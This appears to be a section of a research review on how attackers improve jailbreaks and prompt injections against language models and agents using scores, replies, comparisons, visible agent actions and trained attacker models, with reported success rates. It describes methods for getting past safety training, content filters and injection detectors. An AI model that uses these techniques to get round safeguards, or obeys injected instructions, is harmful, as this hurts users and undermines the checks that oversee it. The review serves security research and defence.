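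*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) tested how much gradients help Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method that uses them to shortlist token replacements and then measures how well each one works. Across 50 examples, the search did about equally well on average with a random shortlist as with the normal one, so the gradient of the score used in this test was little help. Access to the model's internals was still useful, because Pandya and colleagues got much better results with a score based on the model's attention to the attacker's text.

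Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that gradients helped somewhat. On an open model, a refined version of GCG needed about half as many queries as the original. A similar version without gradients still beat the original by about 30%, which suggests that gradients saved perhaps a third of the queries. Giving up gradients seems to hurt an attacker on text far less than an attacker on images.

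A chatbot may also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same scores for the same image. Hayase and colleagues found that even the log-probabilities of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct changed between calls with the same prompt and settings. A small improvement in score may therefore be noise, and a prompt that worked during the search may not work again.

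Small edits to text can have large effects, so a search's success depends heavily on its starting point. When Hayase and colleagues started from random text instead of a prompt designed for the task, their search succeeded in only 2 of 20 cases. They note that the starting point barely matters with images.

Jailbreaking also has a different goal from the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack can start from a success, because noise is enough to fool a classifier, and then tries to make the change to the original input small. A jailbreaker does not have to stay close to an original text, but usually has no success to start from and must find one. Even so, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) found that attackers can do this when they learn only whether a safeguard flagged each input.

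The last difference, which favours the attacker, is that an attacking language model can read a reply, while the image methods use only numbers and labels. If a refusal identifies which part of a request was the problem, the attacker can revise that part, whereas a score of 0.2 shows only that the attempt did badly.

### Search guided by log-probabilities

The attack most similar to the score-based image attacks uses log-probabilities. The attacker picks a string that the target should produce and measures how probable it is after each candidate prompt. The attacker keeps a pool of the best candidates, changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that make the string more probable. The attacker can see the probability rise from one in a billion to one in a million long before the string appears in a reply.

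Hayase and colleagues saved queries by first screening thousands of changes to the prompt on a small open model they ran themselves, then sending only the most promising ones to the target. They tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce 574 specific harmful strings. They measured cost in dollars because scoring one prompt took several requests. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings when spending at most 10 cents on each, and on 86.0% when spending at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80, or about 14 cents per string. The starting prompt they designed worked for 28% of the strings before any search, so the search accounts for only part of the success.

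They also attacked a content filter from OpenAI that returns a score for each category of harm. After 2,000 requests, each containing up to 32 texts, they had found one short piece of text that got 99.2% of new harmful strings past the filter when added to them. About a third of the strings in the full set passed with nothing added.

Log-probabilities suit this task because they directly measure how likely the model is to produce the string the attacker wants. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually wants a harmful answer in any wording, so they have to use a proxy, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing, which can mislead the search. On GPT-4.1 mini, a jailbreak search guided by log-probabilities succeeded on 56% of requests, while a search guided only by text succeeded on 98%.

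### Asking the target to compare

*Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced the text-only search. The attacker makes a random change to a candidate and asks the target which version is closer to the goal. If the target picks the new version, the attacker continues from that version.

The researchers first asked the model for a rating from 1 to 100. In a test with images, its answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, which hid small improvements. Asking it to compare the old and new versions worked better. The researchers checked these comparisons against the model's actual scores and found that it wrongly preferred the new version only when the two were nearly equal. It more often rejected a new version that was better, which slows the search without misdirecting it.

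In tests with 50 harmful requests and a budget of 200 queries, the jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests for five models and on 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average ranged from 4.9 queries for GPT-4.1 mini to 79.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. These averages understate the effort involved. The 79.3 probably covers only the successes, because 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and if each failure used the full budget, the average over all requests would be at least 120. On that assumption, the search used about 380 queries per success. The searches also started from prompts that other researchers had written for particular models, and these already worked on 54% of requests for GPT-4 Turbo and 28% for GPT-4.1 mini.

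The method also worked for prompt injection, raising success rates across five models from between 23% and 42% to between 55% and 88%. On GPT-4o, the search succeeded about as often with comparisons (75.0%) as with log-probabilities (76.8%). The attack also succeeded in more than half of the cases on each of the two Claude models tested, which did not reveal log-probabilities. Removing log-probabilities from an interface may therefore give defenders very little protection against this kind of search.

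Zhang, Ding and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they make better comparisons. Their image tests support this for the Qwen family, where the attack succeeded on 5% of images for the smallest model, 21% for a medium one and 47% for the largest. The smallest always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order. But the pattern does not hold generally. GPT-5 mini resisted the attack better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted it better than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. A capable model can also leave the attacker without a signal by refusing to compare, as GPT-4o mini consistently did in the jailbreak tests.

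### Refinement by an attacking model

An attacker can have a second language model read the target's reply and write a better attempt, instead of making random changes. PAIR, one of the best-known of these methods, runs the search as a conversation in which the attacking model is given each result before it tries again. TAP organises the attempts as a tree, so that the search can follow several lines of revision. Both need only the text of the replies and a judge to score them.

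The attacking model can work with very few queries because it proposes meaningful revisions. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced PAIR. By comparison, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues that used the fewest queries still took thousands, although fooling an image classifier is a different task.

This is often not enough against strong defences. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) adapted both methods to prompt injection and tested them on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained by its developers to ignore injected instructions. Averaged over 13 sets of tasks, PAIR succeeded on 16% of cases and TAP on 11%, compared with 4% to 7% for static attacks. Success rates can be much higher on models with weaker defences or none, and in another test TAP succeeded on 54% of cases against GPT-4.1 nano. Yin and colleagues were comparing PAIR and TAP with their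 own method, so they may have tuned the two less carefully than a determined attacker would.

Both methods also start from scratch on every new case, so the attacking model can't use what earlier searches revealed about the target's weaknesses.

### Evolutionary search and fuzzing

Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates. In each generation, the attacker changes some candidates at random, may combine parts of others, and keeps those that score best. The signal can come from any source that ranks the candidates. A yes-or-no signal ranks them poorly, so Nasr and colleagues used a critic model's scores in their search.

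The random-direction method that Ilyas and colleagues used on images belongs to this family. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three such methods on image classifiers. All three usually fooled the classifiers, but in harder settings they differed in success rate and number of queries.

For text, Hayase and colleagues tested AutoDAN, an evolutionary jailbreak method, on their task of getting a model to produce exact strings. One version of AutoDAN succeeded on 1 of 574 strings and the other on none, while their own search succeeded on 39% when it screened candidates with a larger model from the same family as the target. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoDAN, which its developers designed for jailbreaks, where many different replies count as a success. With its default settings, AutoDAN also used only about as many queries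 as 128 rounds of Hayase and colleagues' search, which could run for 500.

Fuzzing, a similar method from software testing, feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that reveal something new, such as a crash, to alter further. *GPTFuzzer* (2023) applies fuzzing to jailbreaks, using an automatic judge instead of crashes to decide which prompts to keep.

### Reinforcement learning and rare successes

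The methods above each search for a single input that works on one case or many. Reinforcement learning instead trains an attacking model to write better attacks in general, and a yes-or-no reward can be enough.

Yin and colleagues describe how this works with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The attacking model writes a group of candidates for the same case, and each gets a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average:

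advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one candidate in a group of ten succeeds, its advantage is 3 and each failure's is about −0.33.

If all ten attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the group gives the model no signal about how to succeed. With a success rate of 1%, this happens in about 90% of groups. Yes-or-no feedback has the same weakness in evolutionary search.

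Rare successes can also harm training, because the attacking model may copy their wording until all its candidates look alike and it stops finding anything new. The CoER attacker started from recorded successes, while RL-Hammer, another trained attacker, practises on an undefended model as well, where successes are common. Yin and colleagues changed the training method to encourage varied output while successes are rare and to give each success more weight.

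An attacker was trained on 100 examples from one set of tasks and tested on 13 sets against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The success rates below are for a single attempt.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| With extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| With varied output only | 57% |
| With both (PISmith) | 87% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |

Every version in the table had the same yes-or-no reward, so the difference between 5% and 87% comes entirely from how the attacker used it. When an attacker trained the standard way fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the defence is sound.

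PISmith succeeded more often against agents when the attack required less of them. When the agent only had to make one wrong decision, PISmith succeeded on 95% to 100% of single attempts, depending on the model. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, where the agent had to choose the right tool and fill in the right details, it succeeded on 62% of single attempts against GPT-4o mini and 24% against GPT-5 nano. Training the attacker on more varied examples raised the GPT-5 nano figure to 52%, so the low result was partly due to the attacker's original training.

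This method makes almost all of its queries during training. Yin and colleagues report that PISmith used fewer queries in total than the search methods, which need a new set of queries for every case. Once trained, the attacker can write an injection for a new case without any feedback on that case. Limiting feedback can therefore stop such an attacker only during training, or if it also prevents the attacker from practicing elsewhere.

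### The methods side by side

The figures in this table are not directly comparable, because the researchers attacked different models, pursued different goals and often started from different prompts. Most of the target models were also small or are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how much effort an attack on a current model would take.

| Method | Signal it needs | How it improves candidates | Reported cost and success |
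|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by log-probabilities | The probability of a chosen string | Changes one token at a time and keeps the best scorers | Hayase and colleagues: 86% of strings with at most 20 cents each |
| Comparisons by the target | The target's choice between two versions | Makes a random change and keeps it if the target picks it | Zhang, Ding and colleagues: 5 to 79 queries on average per jailbreak, probably counting only successes |
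| Refinement by an attacking model | The text of the reply and a judge's score | A second model reads the reply and rewrites the attempt | PAIR: about 20 queries per jailbreak, according to its title. Yin and colleagues: 16% success for injections against a strong defence |
| Evolutionary search and fuzzing | Any score that ranks candidates | Changes or combines candidates and keeps the best | Ilyas and colleagues: a median of 11,550 queries for images. Hayase and colleagues: almost no success with exact strings |
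| Reinforcement learning | A yes or no for each attempt | Adjusts the attacking model's weights | Yin and colleagues: many queries in training, then 87% success in one attempt |

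## What an agent's visible actions tell an attacker

The searches described so far mostly assume that every query returns a reply, a score or at least a label. An attacker who plants text for another person's agent usually gets none of these, because the agent replies only to its user. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains models to write injections, therefore assumes that a realistic attacker cannot observe results live and must practise on other models.

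But agents also act, and people outside the conversation can see the effects of some of those actions.

### Effects that reach the attacker

An attacker may learn that an attack worked by seeing its effects. A message may arrive at an address the attacker controls, a comment may appear on a public page or a listing may disappear from one, or the attacker may gain access to a resource such as a code repository. In these cases the effect that reveals success is also the harm, so a defender cannot hide it without preventing the harm.

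Attackers who steal data normally learn that their injection worked, but those who sabotage a user's work often don't. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a scenario in which an email assistant obeys an injection by marking a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. The attacker would see none of this.

When an injected instruction has no visible effect, the attacker learns very little. The agent may never have opened the page, or a filter may have removed the text. The model may have read the instruction and ignored it, or tried to follow it and got a detail wrong. Or no user may have asked yet for a task that leads the agent to the text, in which case the attack needs no revision. Each of the other explanations calls for a different revision.

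### Four positions

Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker sees, and these strongly affect how the attacker can search.

An attacker who cannot see what an agent does can only repeat attempts without feedback or practise on another system. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, calls an attacker who cannot observe the running agent "realistic".

If the attacker sees only the final effect, they can identify the attempts that worked and send them to other victims. When the effect has content, they learn slightly more than whether the attempt worked. For example, if an email arrives with the wrong text, every step up to sending it must have worked.

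An attacker who can see an agent's intermediate actions can tell where an attempt failed. *IterInject* (2026) assumes an attacker who can follow the agent's actions and their results, but does not know the user's instruction or the model's internal state. The stronger of the two attackers in *AttriGuard* also sees how the defence responds. Attackers can rarely see this much of someone else's agent, although an agent that answers comments in a public code repository does part of its work in public. To get this view, they usually have to run the agent themselves.

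An attacker is in the strongest position when they can add more text while the same task is running. In CoER, Zhang and colleagues pause the run whenever the agent reaches a place the attacker controls. The attacker reads the agent's public actions and their own earlier attempts, writes new text, and the run resumes. Each place works only once, and the agent's next actions determine which other places it reaches. The attacker therefore gets several attempts within one task and can fit each revision to the user's request. Outside a simulation, the attacker would have to control several things that the agent reads during one task and respond in time.

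### LLMail-Inject: five flags but no reply

Entrants in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge could see how far each attempt had got but not what the model wrote. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge and publishes its data. Each entrant wrote an email to a simulated user, whose email assistant then carried out a fixed request, such as summarising recent messages. To succeed, the entrant had to make the assistant send an email that the user had not asked for, with the right recipient and content.

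After each attempt, the organisers returned five yes-or-no flags:

- whether the assistant retrieved the entrant's email
- whether the email got past the detectors
- whether the assistant called its tool for sending email
- whether the recipient was correct
- whether the content was correct

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Its 621 registered participants made 370,724 attempts on 40 combinations of task, model and defence. In a second phase with stronger defences, another 218 people made 90,916 attempts. Both target models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, were small and are now old.

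The table shows how far attempts got in the main phase. It leaves out about 9,000 emails that the assistant never retrieved.

| Stage reached | Got past the detectors | Caught by the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| It also called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| The recipient was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| The content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

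Only the 3,000 attempts at the bottom of the middle column fully succeeded, which is less than 1% of the total.

If we treat all attempts as alike, the five flags together give about 1.7 bits of information per attempt, some 25 times the roughly 0.07 bits from a report of only full success or failure. An attacker who could see only whether an email arrived would get about 0.14 bits. These are upper limits, because entrants could often guess part of the result in advance, and not every bit helped them improve the next attempt.

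Entrants could also see whether the assistant would have obeyed an email the detectors caught. A real attacker would not find this out, because a deployed filter would normally stop the email before the model acted on it. With both flags, entrants could work separately on getting the assistant to obey and on avoiding detection. But the two goals conflicted, because text that worked well on the model also tended to be easier to detect. The assistant called the tool for 19% of the emails the detectors caught and only 4% of those that got past. Some of this difference may come from harmless emails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues think entrants may have sent to see how the detectors behaved.

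Teams made an average of 89 attempts before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and 506 against a language model asked to look for injections. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and the number of attempts varied enormously between teams. Every team received the flags, so we can't tell from the challenge how many attempts the flags saved.

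One team in the second phase said that not seeing the model's replies was a major obstacle that forced it into extensive trial and error. Its first breakthrough always came from a prompt that reliably triggered a tool call, so it relied on a flag that showed partial progress. The winner of the main phase also wanted to read the replies, explaining in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". Microsoft agrees that some real attackers could see the model's output, but points out that entrants succeeded without it.

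Even with detailed feedback, nobody in the second phase beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so they could not tell which change mattered most.

### MUZZLE: diagnosing failures on a private copy

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates the kind of private testing that the winner described. The attacker runs a copy of a web agent and records everything that passes between the agent and its underlying model. Once an injection works on the copy, the attacker can plant it on a real site with an ordinary user's account. The experiments used only simulated websites, including a forum, a marketplace and a code-hosting site.

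When an attempt fails, a model diagnoses the cause from the record. If the agent saw the text and ignored it, the system rewrites the text. If the text never reached the agent or arrived cut short, the system puts it somewhere else. In one test, Syros and colleagues turned this diagnosis off and made the system use a fixed title field. The text was too long for the field, so every attempt failed, and the system could not identify the cause. An attacker who watched only for a final effect would also struggle to learn why an attempt failed.

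The main experiment tested 11 attack goals, five times each, against an agent based on GPT-4o. The first attempt fully succeeded in 9 of the 55 runs, and up to five rounds of revision raised this to 18. The number of runs in which the agent at least adopted the attacker's goal rose only from 40 to 43, so the later rounds mainly turned half-finished attacks into complete ones. This kind of progress depends on seeing the agent's intermediate actions, because without them a half-finished attack may look the same as one the agent ignored.

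It is unclear how much of the gain came from the diagnosis, because the experiment did not test repeated attempts without it. If every run had the same 16% chance of success, a second attempt without the diagnosis would have raised the total from 9 to about 16, while the first round of revision raised it to 14. Repetition alone would probably have achieved fewer than 16, because some goals were much harder than others. The first attempts also used feedback, since the system had refined its text against the agent's model before planting it.

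Syros and colleagues report 44 attacks across all the models and agents they tested, which matches the number of fully successful runs out of 100. In a separate comparison, their injections succeeded in 87% of 30 runs, compared with 20% for a fixed template from earlier work. That gap probably overstates their system's advantage, because they chose goals on which it had already succeeded.

Agent-E uses one model to plan and another to operate the browser, and the planner is told only whether each step succeeded. Attacks on it succeeded in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for an agent in which a single model does both jobs. Syros and colleagues think this is because the planner cannot see what a hijacked browser model is doing and so cannot intervene. The samples are small, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that hiding one model's actions from another within an agent can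 hurt the defender.

Practising on a copy is also fast. One successful search took about 15 minutes, including time to reset the simulated sites. An attacker who relied on real victims might wait days for a single result.

### What a replica lacks

An attacker's replica can be very close to the target, because anyone can install an open-source agent or open an account with a commercial one and see how the same product behaves. But the attacker can't copy the victim's situation: the user's request, the other emails or pages in the model's input, any saved memories, and the moment when the agent reads the planted text.

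*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes these differences as one of the main challenges in moving an attack from a private test to a live target. Its system also practises on its own agent and studies how that agent checks suspicious requests. It uses the agent's reasons for refusing and the evidence the agent looked for to guide the next revision. It then stores general strategies and chooses among them for the live target, using only what an outsider can see.

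Knowing the victim's exact situation apparently helps an attacker, but attacks can often succeed without it. Abdelnabi and colleagues took attacks from their email challenge and gave them, unchanged, to a coding agent with a different task and instructions. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 58% to 37%. These attacks did not have to pass any detectors, but the entrants had written them for another setting and other models.

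### How far attacks transfer between models

Sometimes the attacker does not know which model the victim uses. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studies authors who hide instructions in a paper to get a better score from an AI reviewer. The attacker tries out the instructions on a simulated reviewer and hopes they also work on the real one.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Entrants wrote text for one fixed place in a conversation, saw how the agent responded, and could then ask for an official verdict. They asked for one on about a quarter of their attempts, and 13% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts. Seeing the response evidently helped entrants recognise promising attempts before any judge scored them.

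For most models, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the success rate did not steadily improve. Sharp increases for two models coincided with the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios. One entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models, which shows that a single discovery can produce many successes.

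The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

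Successful attacks often failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. At least half of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked a second time. A transfer rate of 44% to 81% is high, given that even rerunning attacks on the same model does not give 100%.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on the weaker DeepSeek-R1.

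Part of this asymmetry may come from the scenarios. Entrants in the Gray Swan competition beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, probably the easier ones, where other models would also have been weak. The sample for Opus 4.5 was small, with only 44 attacks. Entrants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

Still, the pattern suggests that an attacker should practise on the most robust model available, though attacks on such a model rarely succeed, so the attacker has few successes to learn from. Against an easy target, attacks succeed too early to be refined much. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, the search against a DeepSeek reviewer ended after 1.1 rounds on average, because the reviewer gave high scores almost immediately. The resulting text raised GPT-5's score by only 0.15 points, while text refined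 against GPT-5 raised scores by 2.2 to 2.7 points on all three models tested.

Attacks also become somewhat less useful when developers release new models. The set of attacks from the competition worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. These results are from late 2025, so they may be a poor guide to current models. Gray Swan continued to hold the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

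Results conflict on whether attacks tuned on openly released models transfer to frontier models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks developed with white-box access to open models did not. *SEAL* (2026), which attacks agents through the tools they use, found that some of its attacks did, including to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Its attacks also transferred better from Qwen, which was harder to attack, to Llama models than from Llama models to Qwen. The two papers study different kinds of attack, so both results may be right. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), attackers trained against GPT-5 nano and newer GPT-5.6 models also worked on other models and another benchmark, much like the attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained.

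An attacker can also use feedback that other people collected. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks from their challenge into 12 general types and write 500 new attacks, without feedback from the models they would be tested on. The new attacks again had no detectors to get past, and 18% worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

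## Experiments that compare attackers with and without feedback

An attacker who makes more attempts succeeds more often, even if they learn nothing from the replies. To measure what feedback adds, an experiment has to compare two attackers with the same target and number of attempts, only one of whom sees the feedback. Few experiments do this. Many compare an attacker who learns from repeated attempts with one who gets a single try, or a skilled and well-informed attacker with text copied from an old dataset. The differences in success rate are large, but it is often unclear how much of them comes from feedback.

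### What theory guarantees

In principle, feedback cannot harm a good enough attacker, who can always ignore it. For a fixed agent, set of cases and number of injections, Zhang and colleagues write this as an inequality:

best success rate with full feedback ≥ best success rate with partial feedback

*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) proves a similar result for feedback that a system blurs instead of hiding. The paper is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, and asks how many queries it takes to recover one. Let h be the hidden model, q the query and y the detailed reply. Suppose the system produces a coarser reply z from y by some rule R, which may involve chance:

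P(z | h, q) = Σ_y R(z | y, q) · P(y | h, q)

An attacker who gets the detailed replies can use R to convert them into coarse ones, then run any attack designed for coarse replies with the same number of queries. For example, someone who sees which label a classifier chose can also tell whether it chose one particular label. The proof assumes that each reply depends only on the hidden model and the current query, so it doesn't cover systems that react to earlier queries.

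Neither result shows how large the gain is, and it can be zero. Zhang and colleagues note that their inequality does not establish a gain for any particular trained attacker. A defender also cannot infer the gain from how often each reply appears. *What Response Marginals Miss* describes two systems that, for every fixed query, give each reply with the same frequency as each other, on average over the possible hidden models. The best attacker needs a different number of queries for each system.

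### Hiding feedback from a trained attacker

In the most tightly controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the attacker they had trained for CoER and removed parts of its usual input. The target was an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with no CoER defence training. The attacker and agent stayed fixed throughout. Each of the 1,187 cases paired an ordinary task, such as shopping, banking or travel, with an attack goal, and the attacker could make up to three injections while the agent worked on the task.

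Before each injection, the attacker normally receives a trace of up to 6,000 characters, with the user's request followed by the agent's public messages, tool calls and results. It also receives its earlier attempts, what the agent did after each one, and a note that each one failed.

| What the attacker saw | Successes in 1,187 cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.75% |
| Everything except the agent's behaviour after each attempt | 437 | 36.82% |
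| History from other tasks instead of its own | 427 | 35.97% |
| Everything except its own earlier attempts | 425 | 35.80% |
| Neither trace nor history | 351 | 29.57% |

Removing all the feedback reduced the attacker's successes by 109, or about 9 percentage points. The agent also completed 51.6% of tasks safely, up from 40.7%.

The experiment used one random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In a separate evaluation on the same cases with three seeds, success rates against the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. That much variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 9 points, but it could explain gaps of 2 or 3. The loss from removing earlier attempts is especially doubtful because it shrinks from 3 points to about 1 among cases that reached an injection point, and the attacker can't influence whether a case reaches its first one.

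The 9-point gap probably overstates the value of feedback on earlier attempts. When the attacker lost the trace, it also lost the user's request and everything the agent had done before the first injection. That information helps an attacker write a convincing first attempt, but it isn't feedback on how an attempt turned out. Consistent with this, an attacker given history from other tasks still recovered 76 of the 109 lost successes, perhaps because it could still see the trace.

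A second experiment helps to separate additional attempts from informed ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the same attacker full information and varied the number of injections allowed:

| Injections allowed per task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.56% |
| 2 | 37.24% |
| 3 | 39.26% |
| No limit | 42.12% |

When the attacker could see how the agent reacted, its success rate was about 10 percentage points higher with three injections than with one. Without that feedback, it succeeded on 36.82% of cases with three injections, about 8 points more than with one. On this comparison, roughly four-fifths of the gain came from having more attempts and one-fifth from seeing their results, though these shares are rough because the smaller part is only about 2 points.

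The experiment also gave the attacker little chance to benefit from feedback. It had at most two revisions, its history included only the first 200 characters of the agent's next action, and it was instructed to try something completely different after each failure. An attacker who refines near misses over dozens of attempts could gain much more. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues had trained the attacker with full feedback, so inputs with parts missing were unfamiliar to it. A comparison with an attacker trained without feedback would be fairer and might show a smaller gap.

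Feedback made no practical difference against the fully trained CoER agent. The attacker succeeded on at most 0.17% of cases regardless of the number of injections, so it almost never had a success to learn from. Separate attempts did slightly better. Four versions of the attacker each ran twice on every case, with nothing carried over between runs, and the share of cases with at least one success rose from 0.25% after one run to 4.97% after eight. Eight attempts that each had a 0.25% chance of success would be expected to reach only about 2%. The rest of the increase probably came from using several versions of the attacker, which may have had different strengths.

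In another benchmark, the injections were written by GPT-5.4, which was not part of the training process and could rewrite an injection at most once after it failed. It succeeded on 14.1% of cases against the CoER agent and 37.4% against the untrained agent.

### Attackers with and without a memory

A simpler way to isolate feedback is to give two attackers the same number of attempts but show only one of them the results of its earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) does this as part of a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, a target model does a task, such as reviewing code or extracting action items from a meeting transcript, using material that includes text from an attacker. The attacker is also a model and gets up to 15 rounds. The target starts a new session in every round, so it can't learn from earlier attacks. The attacker normally sees its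 previous texts, the target's replies and the automatic scorer's feedback.

Jain and colleagues ran the memory test in three scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as both attackers and targets. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it had its history and in none of 36 when it didn't, although it had 15 attempts per contest either way. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00007). Without the history, the attacker made up to 540 attempts and never succeeded, so simply repeating attempts was a poor strategy here. Two of the 13 successes are debatable because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a clear difference of 11 to none.

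The gap is far wider than in CoER, partly because the conditions differed. These attackers had 15 attempts instead of three, so those with feedback had more to learn from. Feedback also had more room to raise the success rate, because first attempts almost never worked on these targets, whereas they worked on the untrained agent in CoER more than a quarter of the time.

The target's replies explain only part of the gap, however. The attacker without a history couldn't see its own earlier texts either, so it may have written nearly the same thing 15 times. Testing a third attacker that could see its earlier texts but not the replies would show how much variety alone helps.

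The benefit also depended heavily on the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 had 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 had two, although both had access to the same history. Over the full benchmark, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. These rates may reflect some models' refusals to write attacks as well as differences in skill.

Wallace and colleagues' comparison of independent and sequential attempts had a similar design. The target, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, had to obey a rule in its system or developer message, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to try to make it break that rule. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model with no training in refusing requests or in attacking. Sequential attempts did better, but more queries also raised the success rate of independent attempts, which used no feedback.

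The sequential attacker got unusually rich feedback, which could include comments from judge models. It could also edit earlier attacks and write programs to generate new ones. The experiment therefore compares repeated sampling with the combination of feedback and these other abilities. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies would probably gain less.

*SIR* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, compares two versions of an attacker over ten rounds. Both start with the same general principles, but one can also use strategies that a model extracted from failed attempts. These strategies made the attacker more successful. The comparison is fair for the ten rounds, but an attacker with a fixed total budget would also have to count the queries used in the failed attempts.

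Another design reduces the feedback to a single score. *Proteus* (2026) does this with an attacker that writes malicious skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do) and tries to get them past a defence. With structured feedback, the attacker succeeded on four of five starting cases within five rounds. With only a score for each attempt, it succeeded on three, a difference of just one case. A random program that used no feedback succeeded on none, but it also replaced the language model that wrote the revisions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

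Jain and colleagues also found that an Opus attacker succeeded less often when the target could see the earlier rounds, in 17 of 54 contests compared with 31 of 54 when the target started afresh each round. The attacker's instructions still described a target without memory, which might have put the attacker at a disadvantage. But when the researchers changed the instructions to describe a target with memory, the attacker succeeded even less often, in 8 of 54 contests. In a continuing conversation, failed attempts seem to give useful feedback to the target as well as the attacker.

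### One attempt against many

Most of the large published gaps between attackers with and without feedback come from comparing a single attempt with a series of attempts. In the main part of their benchmark, Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests, using the same three models as attackers and targets. They counted how many contests the attacker would have won if scoring had stopped earlier.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All targets |
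|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Scoring only the first round would have made these models look almost perfectly secure. The success rate was still rising after 15 rounds, so the last row does not show the highest rate attackers could reach.

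The rates depend on how the benchmark defines success. An earlier conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. A broader definition in the revised paper raises the total from 108 successes to 152. In some of the additional successes, the target merely repeated a secret the attacker had supplied.

The table can't show whether repetition alone caused the rise. If every round had the same 0.3% chance of success as the first, the repetition formula predicts about 4.7% after 15 rounds, well below the observed 11.4%. But the first round produced only three successes, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and then repetition alone would give about 13%. The memory test is much better evidence that the attackers were learning.

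The timing of the successes fits that explanation. The first round produced three successes, the next two rounds about 16 each, and the remaining twelve about six each. Attackers apparently gained most from the first one or two replies. Some may also have used the first round to explore, knowing they had 14 more.

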